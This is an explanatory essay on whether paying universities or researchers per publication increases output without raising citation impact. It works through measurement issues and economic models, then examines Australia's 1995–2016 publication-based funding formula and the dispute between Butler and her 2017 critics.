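# Does paying for publication counts raise the volume of research but not its impact?

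## How paying for papers works, and how volume and impact are measured

Under payment for publications, the money that universities or researchers receive depends on how many papers they publish. In performance-based research funding, a government divides part of universities' core public money according to their research results, often including publication counts. With a cash-per-publication bonus, a university or state agency pays authors directly for each eligible paper. In *Research Performance Based Funding Systems*, a comparison for the European Commission, Jonkers and Zacharewicz (2016) found that most EU member states had adopted some form of performance-based funding, partly to give universities a reason to improve and partly to concentrate money in the best of them.

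Paying for publications is often said to raise the volume of research but not its impact. Tonta and Akbulut (2019), in *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?*, reach roughly that view of the earlier literature, finding some evidence that subsidies increase the number of papers but no similar increase in citations. Shin, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-based research funding and its impacts on research performance*, are more favourable. They reviewed 33 articles on 11 countries and found generally positive outcomes, though these varied with the design of the system. The question also matters outside universities, because programmes that try to enlarge a young research field, such as AI safety, report counts of papers and of people trained.

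The answer depends on how volume and impact are measured. Each can be measured in several ways, and two measures of impact can move in opposite directions after the same policy change.

### Forms of payment

Funding formulas usually work through points. Schneider's *Publications or Citations* describes the version that Norway devised and Denmark adopted. Universities earn points for each publication, and once a year the government divides a fixed sum by the total number of points to set the value of each one. If the sum is 100 million euros and the universities hold 20,000 points in total, each point is worth 5,000 euros. If every university then publishes a quarter more, there are 25,000 points worth 4,000 euros each, and every university receives the same amount as before. A university receives more money only if its points grow faster than those of the others, and it receives less if its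 points stay the same while theirs grow.

Sivertsen, in *Problems and considerations in the design*, listed Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Flanders, Norway, Poland and Slovakia as places that put such indicators directly into the formula every year. In Italy, Lithuania, Portugal and the United Kingdom, expert panels judged the research instead, sometimes with publication statistics available. Rushforth, Sivertsen and colleagues (2025), in *A new typology of national research assessment systems*, followed 13 countries from 2010 to 2024 and found that several gradually moved from narrow ideas of excellence towards broader criteria.

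Payment can be flat or graded. Under a flat rate, as in South Africa, every eligible paper earns the same amount, and the list of eligible journals is the only check on quality. Under a graded rate, as in Norway's formula, a paper in a more prestigious journal earns more. Bonuses to authors vary in the same way. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) collected 168 bonus policies from 100 Chinese universities. It found 31 flat rates, 49 rates that rose with the journal's impact factor (the average number of citations to its recent papers), 99 that depended on the journal's rank group and 15 that depended on the paper's own citations. Some policies combined methods.

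A bonus goes to the person who wrote the paper, while formula money goes to the university and affects a researcher only if the university passes the incentive on, through department budgets, promotions or pressure from a dean. Hicks (2012) concluded from the literature that the competition for prestige a funding system creates is a powerful incentive, and that the importance of the money itself is partly an illusion. If that is right, a small payment per paper can still change behaviour even when it goes to the university, and the size of the payment is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

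### Counting papers

Most papers now have several authors, so researchers' publication lists can grow without more papers being written. If N researchers write P distinct papers with k authors each, and every author lists all their papers, the average publication list has (P × k)/N entries. Ten researchers who write 20 papers in pairs have an average of four papers on their lists. If they write the same 20 papers in groups of four, the average is eight. Fractional counting avoids this inflation by dividing the credit for each paper among its authors.

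Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, applied the correction to more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions in five broad fields of science, engineering and health, using publication records from 1996 to 2024. Later cohorts appeared on more papers than earlier ones, but once Leibel divided the credit, their output was stable or falling in every field. A payment that gives each coauthor or institution a whole paper's credit therefore makes it easy to raise the count by adding names.

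A count can also rise because researchers change where they publish. Most studies of payment for papers measure volume by counting papers in the Web of Science, the main commercial index of journals, and many payment schemes reward only papers in journals that it covers. A researcher who switches from a local journal outside the index to one inside it adds to the measured volume without writing anything more.

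### Measuring impact

Citation impact is how often later publications cite a paper, usually averaged over a group's papers. A few heavily cited papers can distort a plain average. If nine papers have 2 citations each and a tenth has 182, the average is 20, although no paper has close to 20 citations. Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, reports that this can happen even with the average for a whole university or country.

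Average citation counts also mislead when they are compared across fields and years. Biochemists cite much more than mathematicians, so the typical biochemistry paper collects about ten times as many citations. Waltman illustrates the effect of age with a 2005 paper that has 25 citations, in a field where papers from that year average 40, and a 2010 paper that has 10 citations, where papers from that year average 5. A field-normalised citation score divides each paper's citations by the world average for its field and year, which gives 0.63 for the older paper and 2.0 for the newer one. A group's score is the mean of these ratios, and 1.0 is the world average. Studies of countries often use a relative citation impact of this kind. Because it is a ratio, a country's figure can fall when other countries improve, even if its own papers are as good as before.

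The top 10% share is the proportion of a group's papers that are among the tenth most cited in their field and year. A paper with 5,000 citations counts the same as one that just clears the threshold, so the share is much steadier than the average number of citations per paper.

Journal quartiles rate journals, not individual papers. Analysts rank the journals in a field by impact factor and divide the list into four equal groups, from Q1 at the top to Q4 at the bottom. The groups contain equal numbers of journals but very different numbers of papers. According to figures that Tonta and Akbulut cite for 2014, between 36% and 46% of papers in the science edition of the ranking appeared in Q1 journals and only 13% to 17% in Q4, so a country with 40% of its papers in Q1 is about average. The boundaries between quartiles also vary by ranking. The Chinese Academy of Sciences puts only the top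 5% of journals in Q1 and the whole bottom half in Q4. Quan and colleagues note that the large journal *PLOS ONE* was in Q1 on the standard list but Q3 on the Chinese one.

All of these measure attention among authors. A citation doesn't prove that a result is correct, and a paper that changes how nurses or engineers work may get few citations. Waltman's review describes several more technical limitations. The Web of Science has limited coverage of the social sciences and humanities and favours English-language journals, papers in other languages attract fewer citations, and authors cite themselves. A usable citation count takes two or three years in most fields and five or more in some. When an index adds more nationally oriented journals, whose papers receive few citations, the citation average for some countries can drop considerably even though their researchers are doing the same work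 as before.

### Why payment might change research

The standard economic account comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They consider a worker with several tasks, or one task with several aspects, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker has limited attention and is paid a fixed sum plus a rate for the measured result. A higher rate draws out more effort but also pulls attention away from whatever the employer cannot measure. In their factory example, which is close to the case of publishing, output is easy to count and quality is hard to judge, so piece rates may lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality.

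Their formula for the best rate makes the trade-off exact. Apart from an allowance for risk, which only scales the result down, the rate for the measured task should equal

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task. The fraction, which depends on the worker's own costs, is the effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Suppose that an extra hour of writing up papers is worth 10 to a university, that an hour of checking and rethinking is worth 30, and that each extra hour of writing up takes half an hour from checking. The result is 10 − 15, which is negative, so the university would do better to pay nothing per paper. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if a job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best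 contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus because they like it, which seems true of most scientists.

Whether this carries over to research depends largely on the sign of that fraction. If writing many papers makes a researcher better at writing good ones, the fraction is negative, and payment for volume improves quality too. The model is also compatible with piece rates where someone checks the product. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully. Peer reviewers and the people who draw up lists of eligible journals do this checking for papers, with uneven success.

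A small example shows how large a payment has to be before it does harm. A careful paper takes 500 hours and earns 20 citations; a quick one takes 200 hours and earns 5. Each citation is worth v to the author, in reputation and chances of promotion, and each paper brings a payment b. Per hour of work, the quick paper is the better choice when

(5v + b)/200 > (20v + b)/500,

and this simplifies to b > 5v. Below that point the payment is a pleasant extra and the researcher goes on writing careful papers. Above it, 1,000 hours that used to produce 2 papers and 40 citations produce 5 papers and 25 citations. Real researchers would not all switch at once, since they value citations differently and some of them dislike shoddy work at any price.

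Paying more for papers in better journals changes the result. The careful paper takes two and a half times as many hours as the quick one. If it appears in a better journal and earns at least two and a half times as much, the quick paper is never the better choice, however large the payments are. A flat rate cannot ensure this, and a graded rate does so only if payments rise enough between grades to match the extra work and a journal's standing is a reasonable sign of the care that went into the paper.

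Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the same problem in statistical terms. His original remark, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version, which *Goodhart's Law* (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo) traces to a 1997 article by Strathern, is that a measure loses its value when people start to aim at it. In the example above, a paper indicated 20 citations before the payment and 5 afterwards. An official who still assumed each paper indicated 20 citations would believe that research had more than doubled.

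Paying for citations instead would not obviously solve this. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, examined more than 120 million papers and concluded that self-citation, long reference lists and the sheer number of papers have undermined citation measures too. Schneider argues that citations are a slow and blunt incentive, because they reflect work done years earlier and authors have little direct influence over them, and that they tend to favour those who are already ahead.

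### Dilution and displacement

The researcher who writes 5 quick papers instead of 2 careful ones is an example of displacement, in which strong papers go unwritten because effort has moved to weaker ones. Citations per paper fall from 20 to 5, and total citations fall from 40 to 25.

Average citations per paper can also fall through dilution, when less-cited papers are added to the existing ones without replacing any of them. For example, a university might have 100 papers that average 10 citations. A payment then encourages its staff to write up 50 more studies that they would otherwise have left unpublished, and these average 4 citations. The average for all 150 papers is 8, down from 10, but total citations have risen from 1,000 to 1,200.

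A report that "impact fell" fits either explanation, and the policy lesson is very different in each. Abramo and D'Angelo (2016), in *A farewell to the MNCS and like size-independent indicators*, reject averages because of this ambiguity. They compare two universities with equal resources, one with 100 papers at 10 citations each, the other with those 100 and a further 100 at 5 citations each. The second has an average 25% lower and a total 50% higher, and they think it absurd to call it the worse performer. When they ranked more than 36,000 Italian science professors by average normalised citations, 42.7% of those in the top quarter on a measure that combines output and impact dropped out of the top quarter.

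Waltman and Van Eck (2011), in *The inconsistency of the h-index*, defend the average by arguing that it is meant to describe the typical paper, so it should fall when weak papers are added. That seems right, but it makes the average the wrong measure for judging whether a payment did harm. Abramo and D'Angelo's argument is also limited, because it assumes equal resources. If a government spent heavily to get those 50 extra papers, 200 citations may be a poor return.

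The number of highly cited papers is more informative here than their share. Suppose 10 of the original 100 papers are in the top 10% of their field and none of the 50 new ones are. If the new papers only dilute the total, the share falls from 10% to 6.7% but the number stays at 10. If they displace highly cited papers, the number falls too. The number also needs to be adjusted for how many researchers a country has, because rapid hiring can increase the number of top papers even while payment pulls individual researchers away from their best work.

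### Separating payment from everything else

Volume and impact change for many reasons, and governments often start paying for papers at the same time as they increase research spending generally. In China, research spending grew more than thirtyfold while bonuses were spreading. A randomized trial across countries seems unlikely, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which a policy change affects some people or periods but not others.

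To estimate how payment affects output, a study needs the date payment began, a comparison group and the trend before that date. Suppose a country starts to pay for papers in 2000, and its annual output rises from 1,000 papers to 1,300 by 2005. In a similar country without payment, output rises from 1,000 to 1,200. If the comparison is fair, payment accounts for at most 100 of the 300 extra papers. But suppose that from 1995 to 2000, the first country's annual output had already grown by 100 papers more than the second's. The estimated effect of payment is then zero.

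The comparison group can be another country, a set of universities whose rules stayed the same, or fields that the scheme left out. Comparing authors who claimed a bonus with authors who did not is weaker, because those who claimed one may already have been more productive or more interested in money. Where no comparison group exists, analysts sometimes extend the earlier trend past the date of the change and check whether the actual figures depart from it, a method called interrupted time series. Anything else that happened around that date will then look like an effect of the payment.

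The timing of a change also has to allow for how long research takes. A study begun in response to a new payment may take a year or more to be published, and its citations take another two or three years to accumulate. If a country's citation impact drops in the same year that payment starts, the drop almost certainly has another cause.

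## Australia: the 1995 funding formula and Linda Butler's analysis

Much of the belief that paying per paper harms research comes from Australia. In 1995 the government began allocating part of universities' public funding by the number of publications each produced, regardless of quality. Linda Butler, who studied publication statistics at the Australian National University, found that the universities' output rose steeply in the 1990s, with the largest increase in the least-cited journals. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler (2003) also reported that Australia had fallen behind other countries in citations per paper, and blamed a culture of evaluation that rewarded publication counts. The article has become a standard reference, with 345 citations in Scopus, although later researchers have disputed its conclusions.

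### The formula

Australian universities received public research money mainly through project grants, which research councils awarded after peer review, and through a general operating grant that the government paid to each university. From the start of the 1990s, the government set aside about 5% of the operating grant for research and divided that part by formula. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, traces how the formula grew. At first it counted only a university's outside research income. In 1993 universities began to report details of their publications, and in 1995 the government added publications and research students to the formula. Butler (2002), in *Higher Education at the Crossroads*, a submission to a government review, gives 1992 as the first year covered by the publication data.

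The main fund, which the government called the Research Quantum, was worth A$218.6 million in 1996. That year the formula weighted research income at 82.5%, publications at 12.5% and completed research degrees at 5%. By 2000 the weights were 80%, 10% and 10%. A smaller fund for postgraduate awards also counted publications, at about 5%. A university's total therefore depended far more on winning outside income than on publishing.

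The yearly allocations also worked as a league table. The University of Queensland's *Government research data put UQ in nation's top two* (1998) presents the university's rise from fourth to second as official confirmation of its standing, although its allocation had grown by only about A$2 million since 1995. This fits Hicks's view that competition for prestige is a stronger incentive than the money.

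The definition of a publication changed in the early years. The data covered eight types of publication for 1993 and 22 for 1994. After auditors checked a sample of the 1994 lists, the government cut the number to four: books, book chapters, refereed journal articles and refereed conference papers. A book counted as five units and each of the others as one. An article counted the same in any refereed journal. In her submission, Butler complained that a university earned as much for a pedestrian piece in the "Canberra Journal of Frostbite Studies" as for a ground-breaking one in *Nature*.

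The rules did favour some journals for administrative reasons. Auditors accepted any journal indexed by the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), whose indexes are now part of the Web of Science. For any other journal, the university had to prove that it used referees. Butler observes that an indexed journal was the easiest choice, and she used the same indexes to measure output. Some of the growth she found could therefore be articles that would otherwise have appeared outside those indexes.

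The government paid the money to universities, but *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) reports that many of them passed it on to the departments, or even the individuals, whose publications had earned it. Butler's submission describes some universities using the government's formula unchanged to do this, which she considered totally inappropriate. For researchers at those universities, the funding came close to a personal reward.

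### The price of a paper

University staff were soon quoting the value of a publication to one another. Butler calculated this value for 1996 by dividing the funding that depended on publications by the number of publication units. Publications determined 12.5% of the A$218.6 million Research Quantum (A$27.3 million) and 5.26% of the A$91.7 million postgraduate awards fund (A$4.8 million). The total of A$32.1 million, divided by 42,259 units, gives A$761 per unit.

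| Funding year | Money for publications | Publication units | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | A$32.1 million | 42,259 | A$761 |
| 2000 | A$26.6 million | 24,390 | A$1,089 |
| 2002 | A$88.9 million | 26,877 | A$3,307 |

Between 1996 and 2000, the funding fell by 17%, but the payment per unit rose by 43% because the number of units fell by 42%. There were fewer units because fewer types of publication were eligible, not because universities published less.

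The payment for each publication then tripled because the government distributed much more money by formula. From 2001 it merged the Research Quantum with a small-grants scheme and created a Research Training Scheme, which was worth A$515.6 million in 2002. Publications had a weight of 10% in both schemes and in the postgraduate awards. None of this was new money for the universities as a whole, but the amount that depended on publications rose from A$26.6 million to A$88.9 million. A journal article now brought in more than A$3,000 and a book more than A$15,000.

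These prices slightly overstate what a university gained by publishing one more article, because the fund, like Norway's, was fixed. If the fund is M, the total number of units is U and a university holds a share s of them, one extra unit brings it about

(M/U) × (1 − s).

At the 2002 price, a university with a tenth of all units gained about A$2,980 from one more article, and the other universities together lost the same amount. The income was also delayed, since the 1996 payments rewarded work published in 1993 and 1994. Central Queensland University told the government in 2002 that it spent more on collecting, submitting and verifying its publication lists than the publications earned.

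### Where the extra papers appeared

Because the formula paid the same for every article, Butler expected universities to publish more and to place the additional articles mainly in lower-ranked journals, which are easier to get into. She tested this with a database of all Australian publications in the ISI indexes. Her group had standardised the authors' addresses in the database to distinguish universities from hospitals and government laboratories.

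Butler sorted the journals of the Science Citation Index into quartiles by their average citations per paper, counting only citations made in the same five years as the papers. She repeated this for each five-year window from 1981–85 to 1996–2000, so a journal could change quartile. She then calculated Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quartile. Using shares corrects for the general growth of the index, because a country's share rises only if its output grows faster than everyone else's.

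Between 1981–85 and 1988–92, the universities' share fell by 2% in the top quartile, 8% in the second and 4% in the bottom, and rose only in the third, by 22%. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, it rose in all four quartiles, by 28% in the top, 15% in the second, 55% in the third and 100% in the bottom.

The size of the increase depends somewhat on the starting point. In her 2002 submission, Butler measured from 1990–94, one window later, and reported rises of 24%, 19%, 43% and 67%. The order of the quartiles is nearly the same and the lower half still grew much faster, but the bottom quartile did not double. It also started from a low level. According to the submission, the universities' share of papers in bottom-quartile journals was stable at 0.8% before the rise and was 1.3% after it.

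### The fall in citation impact

Butler began to look at journals because Australia's share of the papers in the ISI indexes was growing while its relative citation impact was poor. The share rose from 2.2% to nearly 2.8% during the 1990s, according to Lab Online's *Australia's scientific research study*, a summary of a report that she published in 2001. Her article in *Research Policy* compares the citation impact of 11 OECD countries and finds that Australia dropped from sixth place in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and that the gap to ninth place kept widening afterwards. The other ten countries were the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany, France, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and Belgium. Australia was eleventh by 1999, according to Lab Online's summary.

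A second summary, Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, adds that Australian citations grew in line with publications but did not regain the ground they lost in the second half of the 1980s. The timing of that loss is central to the later dispute. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the countries are.

Butler attributed the fall to the additional papers having gone mainly to journals with few citations. This would lower the average, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a country publishes 1,000 papers, with 450 in Q1 journals, 250 in Q2, 200 in Q3 and 100 in Q4, and that papers in the four groups average 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations. These numbers are invented, but they roughly match the way papers are spread across quartiles. If each group grows by the percentage Butler found, there are about 1,374 papers, with 576, 288, 310 and 200 in the four groups. Average citations fall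 from 5.1 to 4.8, a drop of 6%, while total citations rise from 5,100 to about 6,580. Because Q4 starts with so few papers, doubling it adds only 100, fewer than the 126 added in Q1.

### Testing other explanations

Butler accepted that the quartile trends alone did not prove the formula was responsible, and she tested several other explanations. One was that the number of universities had grown. Reforms in 1988 had abolished the distinction between universities and colleges that mainly taught, and many former colleges and institutes of technology then took up research. She found that new institutions accounted for less than a third of the additional output. Staff numbers did not explain the rise either. They had grown since the government began to collect publication data, but no faster than before.

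A further test used hospitals, government laboratories and the national research agency CSIRO, which published in the same journals as the universities but received no money under the formula. None of them showed a turning point around 1989–93. CSIRO's share of world papers declined, although its number of papers stayed steady. Hospitals' share of top-quartile papers rose throughout the period, and they still published very little in the bottom quartile. The government laboratories' shares of both quartiles stayed roughly level.

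This is probably her best evidence, because it makes a change in the index or in Australian science generally an unlikely cause. But these institutions are far from an ideal comparison group, because they often wrote papers jointly with universities and CSIRO was under growing pressure to earn outside income. More importantly, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the formula from the effects of other changes specific to universities, such as the 1988 reforms.

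Butler's main calculation had ranked all science journals together. In 1996–2000, a chemistry journal needed 3.61 citations per paper to reach the top quartile of its field, while a mathematics journal needed only 1.86. If Australian universities had merely expanded in fields with low citation rates, that growth would have looked like a move to weaker journals. She also repeated the quartile analysis within each field, which removes that possibility.

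| Field | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sciences together | 28% | 15% | 55% | 100% |
| Mathematical sciences | 1% | 43% | 34% | 77% |
| Physical sciences | 42% | 63% | 18% | 85% |
| Chemical sciences | 24% | −17% | 124% | 137% |
| Earth sciences | 4% | 28% | 31% | 88% |
| Biological sciences | 18% | 25% | 27% | 74% |
| Engineering and technology | 37% | 42% | 75% | 117% |
| Agricultural, veterinary and environmental sciences | 14% | 48% | 52% | 144% |
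| Medical and health sciences | 22% | 18% | 84% | 82% |
| Social sciences | 13% | 63% | 28% | 65% |

*Change in Australian universities' share of world papers from 1989–93 to 1996–2000, from Butler's 2004 chapter.*

The bottom quartile grew most in every field except medicine, where it grew about as much as the third. In the social sciences, the second quartile grew almost as much as the bottom one. The physical sciences differed most from the general pattern, with a 42% rise in the top quartile. Butler found that neither Australia's strength in astronomy nor large Australian journals moving between quartiles had any effect on this, and she had no other explanation.

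Individual universities varied more. Butler examined 28 that had published at least 100 papers in 1988–92. Four had grown faster in the 1980s than in the 1990s. Fifteen of the other 24 grew fastest in the bottom quartile, four in the third, four in the second and one, James Cook University, in the top. The University of Adelaide increased its share of bottom-quartile papers by 206% and of top-quartile papers by 23%. At the University of Queensland the figures were 82% and 78%. Butler attributes such differences to the mixed signals researchers receive from grant panels, promotion committees and colleagues in their discipline, who all reward different things. The variation also means that the formula did not force any particular response.

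Her submission also compares two universities more closely, which she calls X and Y. They had similar research interests and large medical schools, the mergers after 1988 hardly affected either, and both changed how they managed research in the late 1980s. University X began distributing a significant part of its research money by a formula that gave publication counts a large role. University Y put more money into selected disciplines and recruited promising young researchers. It also used publication counts, but for a share of its budget only a quarter the size of X's. The relative citation impact of the journals in which Y's staff published had been steady at below 0.8 (where 1.0 is the world average) and improved markedly in the 1990s. At X, it fell faster and for longer than at universities generally, then partly recovered.

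The comparison suggests that a university can choose its response to a national formula, but it is weak evidence about the effect of paying for publication counts. It covers only two universities, and they differed in more than their use of counts. Between 1988 and 2000 the number of research-only staff rose by 113% at Y and 46% at X, and that hiring alone could have raised Y's standing. Y also started from a low level, so it had more room to improve. X's decline began from a peak in 1985, some years before it adopted its formula.

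Butler also cited Spain as a sign that scientists elsewhere respond to payment. Researchers there had increased their output in indexed journals after the government offered salary bonuses.

### Was it good news?

When Butler released her figures, some people told her they were good news because Australian universities were publishing more in the best journals. It hardly mattered, they said, that the universities were publishing even more in the weakest. Butler conceded that they might be right, but she objected that the government had meant the formula to distribute money according to research quality, which publication counts do not measure.

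That is a fair criticism of the formula, but it leaves open whether Australian science lost anything. The decline in impact she reports is in citations per paper relative to other countries, a measure that dilution alone can lower. The quartile figures look much more like dilution than displacement. Universities' share of top-quartile papers fell by 2% during the 1980s and then rose by 28%. If researchers had been giving up careful work on a large scale to write quick papers, top-quartile output should have grown more slowly than before, but it grew faster.

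Some displacement could still have occurred. Without the formula, the top-quartile share might have grown by 35% instead of 28%, and no comparison within Australia can rule that out. But Butler's data are hard to use as evidence that payment destroyed good research, because universities published more in top journals in every field.

### From the 1999 proposal to removal in 2017

Critics raised problems with the publications component soon after 1995, and by 1999 the government agreed. That June the education minister, David Kemp, issued a discussion paper which said the component had probably "stimulated an increased volume of publication at the expense of quality". The paper also cited unreliable data and the cost of collecting them, and proposed dropping publications from all future formulas.

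Many universities objected, and they had money at stake. Publications officially decided 10% of the Research Quantum, but universities with little outside income got a larger share of their own allocation from them. More than half of the universities got over 10% of their allocation from publications, including five that got over 20% and one that got over 40%. The older, research-intensive universities were mostly at or below 10%. The vice-chancellors' committee, which represented all 36 institutions in the scheme, argued that publications were the only available measure of quality that could work across the whole sector. In December the government published its final policy, *Knowledge and innovation* (Kemp, 1999), without the proposal. Publications kept their 10% weight, and the reforms then applied it to far more money.

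In 2002, another government review asked whether to remove the publications component or add some measure of quality. Butler wanted the government to drop the component at once, develop a replacement after proper research and, in the meantime, pay universities the average of their last three years' allocations so that those most dependent on publications would not suffer. She also made her case in a letter to *Nature*, *A list of published papers is no measure of value* (Butler, 2002), which was more cautious about removal. O'Neill (2002), in *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, reports her warning that an ill-considered change could cause as many problems as the existing formula. Most universities still wanted to keep the component. Some were open to including quality, but few knew of any way to measure it beyond journal impact factors and raw citation counts.

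A few years later the government planned to replace the formula with expert judgement. *Using a balanced approach to bibliometrics* (Butler, 2008) describes a Research Quality Framework in which panels would read each researcher's four best works from a six-year period, with citation statistics to help them. Butler had led the group that chose those statistics. Publication counts outlasted the plan. In November 2015 the Department of Education's *Review of Research Policy and Funding Arrangements*, led by Ian Watt, found that publications still had a weight of 10% in four of the six block-grant schemes. Those four schemes distributed about A$1.33 billion in 2015, so roughly A$133 million depended on publications.

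Watt recommended removing publications from the formula, but for different reasons from those given in 1999. He called publications a very important measure of academic productivity and did not claim that paying for them had damaged quality. He argued that promotions and global university rankings already gave academics much stronger reasons to publish than a component worth less than 10% of the block grants. He also argued that, in the schemes for research students, publications were a poor guide to the quality of a university's training. If Watt was right about the strength of other incentives in 2015, the formula may have been a minor influence in the 1990s as well, although its influence would have been stronger at universities that passed the money on to individuals.

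There was little resistance this time. Campus Morning Mail's *Plus the feds specify what they want researched* reports that one group of universities questioned the change because it might harm the humanities and social sciences. In May 2016 the government accepted all the review's recommendations, and it removed publications from the formula starting with the 2017 grants. Creative Matters' *Student Completions And Research Income Drivers Of New Research Block Grant Arrangements* (2016) quotes the new calculation method, which confirms the removal. The Department of Education and Training's *2014 & 2015 Research Income and HDR Completions Data*, the figures used for the 2017 grants, notes that the department had stopped collecting publication data.

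The publication component lasted from 1995 to 2016, and its influence faded slowly after that. Under the Australian Government's *Turnbull Government response*, no university's research support could fall below 95% of the previous year's amount, adjusted for inflation, during the first four years. The new formula for research training was to be phased in between 2017 and 2020, with the rest of each year's money divided according to the previous year's allocations. During this transition, universities still received some money based partly on their old publication counts.

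## Australia: the 2017 reanalysis and the dispute over cause and effect

Fourteen years after Butler's article, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) repeated her analysis over a longer period and rejected its main conclusions in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*. They found that Australia's share of the world's papers and the quality of its research both rose after the government introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They concluded that any effect the funding had on quality was positive. The *Journal of Informetrics* published the article with comments from Butler and several other specialists, and the three researchers then replied.

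The article claims that the data now available contradict Butler's statement that output rose while its impact declined, and that the decline is hard to find even in a reconstruction of the data she used. The second claim is more damaging, because the first could be true even if her result was reasonable when she published it. The second is also more doubtful, since other analysts had found a decline in the same index years before Butler's article appeared.

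Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and asked why they differ. They differ partly because the two sides use "impact" in different senses. Butler's evidence concerned citations per paper relative to other countries. Van den Besselaar and colleagues describe her as claiming that Australia's total impact fell, and they reply that the total "greatly increased". Adding less-cited papers can lower the average while raising the total, so a rise in the total would not prove Butler wrong. But the two sides also disagree about the average. According to Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018), in *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior by the subjects*, the reanalysis also found that the average impact per paper rose after the formula came in.

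The two sides also used different measures and studied different years. Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings publications*, attributes the new result to additional data and to indicators based on citations of individual articles, whereas Butler had relied heavily on journal rank. Purnell reports that the critics' main objection was that Butler studied a period too early to show the policy's effects.

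### The fall in impact came before the money

Butler reported that Australia dropped from sixth to tenth place among 11 countries between 1988 and 1993, but the government did not pay for publications until 1995. The best evidence on the years before the payments began comes from *Australian Science* (1996), in which the Bureau of Industry Economics, a government research centre, compared 79 countries using ISI data for 1981 to 1994. The decline it re-examined was already well known. *Science Watch*, an ISI journal, had reported it in 1993, and Butler and her colleague Paul Bourke had studied it in *A Crisis for Australian Science?*, a 1994 monograph.

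| Year of publication | Australia's share of world papers | Relative citation impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2.13% | 1.008 |
| 1986 | 2.15% | 0.997 |
| 1987 | 2.13% | 0.942 |
| 1988 | 2.08% | 1.014 |
| 1989 | 2.11% | 0.936 |
| 1990 | 2.09% | 0.888 |
| 1991 | 2.09% | 0.875 |
| 1992 | 2.09% | 0.878 |
| 1993 | 2.19% | 0.881 |

*Australian papers in the ISI index, with citations counted up to 1994. From the Bureau of Industry Economics.*

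Relative citation impact fell by 14% between 1988 and 1991 and then stayed level until 1993. Starting from 1988 exaggerates the fall somewhat, because that year was unusually good. Measured from 1987, the drop is 7%. The bureau's five-year figures, which smooth out such jumps, fell by 11%, from 0.972 for 1985–89 to 0.867 for 1990–94. Australia fell from ninth among the 79 countries in 1981–85 to sixteenth in 1990–94.

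The five-year figures can give the impression that the decline was still going on when the formula was introduced. They count only citations made within the same five years, so a paper from 1990 had up to five years to attract citations and a paper from 1994 had one at most. The figure for 1990–94 therefore mostly reflects papers from the early part of the period. The yearly figure rose to 0.949 in 1994, but the bureau considered the rise an illusion, because authors cite English-language papers sooner than papers in other languages, which inflates Australia's figure for the latest year of the data. The 1993 figure had been inflated in the same way and dropped considerably when ISI updated its index.

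Australia's share of papers changed later than its impact. The share was flat at about 2.1% until 1992 and began to rise in 1993, when universities started to report their publications. The rise up to 1994 is weak evidence by itself, since the share had been just as high in 1981, but it continued to nearly 2.8% by the end of the decade. The timing of the increase in volume is therefore roughly consistent with the formula having caused it, whereas the fall in impact came several years too early to be explained that way.

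In absolute numbers, the expansion had begun before 1993, so the earlier growth cannot be a response to the formula either. Australian scientists published nearly 40% more papers in 1994 than in 1988, after an increase of less than 14% between 1981 and 1987. World output also grew faster in the later period, which is why Australia's share hardly moved at first.

### Could universities have reacted in advance?

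According to Purnell, Butler replied to the timing objection that Australian universities knew about the changes and were responding to them well before the government formally introduced them. That is plausible for the last year or two before the money arrived. A university that had to report its publications in 1993 could guess that funding might follow, and the 1996 payments did reward work published in 1993 and 1994.

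Anticipation of the payments is a much less plausible explanation for the years in which impact fell. Papers published in 1989 and 1990 came largely from research done in the late 1980s, so scientists would have had to change how they worked six or seven years before payments for publications began. The first version of the formula counted only outside income, which gave them no direct reason to write more papers.

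Butler's earlier findings also fit the objection. According to Lab Online's summary of her 2001 report, citations only kept pace with publications during the 1990s. If so, average impact was roughly steady while the formula was in use. Her later statement that the gap between Australia and the ninth-placed country kept widening can still be true, because that country may have been improving.

### Other explanations for the decline

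The Bureau of Industry Economics considered twelve possible explanations and did not settle on one. Its most useful evidence is probably its comparison with other countries. Between 1981–85 and 1990–94, relative citation impact fell by about 0.9% a year in Australia, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Norway did not start distributing money by publication points until 2006, and Denmark adopted the Norwegian model after that, so a decline of this size can happen without payment for publications.

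Australia's impact fell in 15 of 20 scientific fields, compared with nine in the average country, which suggests a general cause rather than problems in a few disciplines. A shift towards fields with low citation rates explains little of the decline. When the bureau held the mix of fields constant, the five-year figure still fell from 0.957 to 0.878, compared with 0.867 without the adjustment. CSIRO was not responsible either, since its citations per paper grew about twice as fast as those of Australia as a whole.

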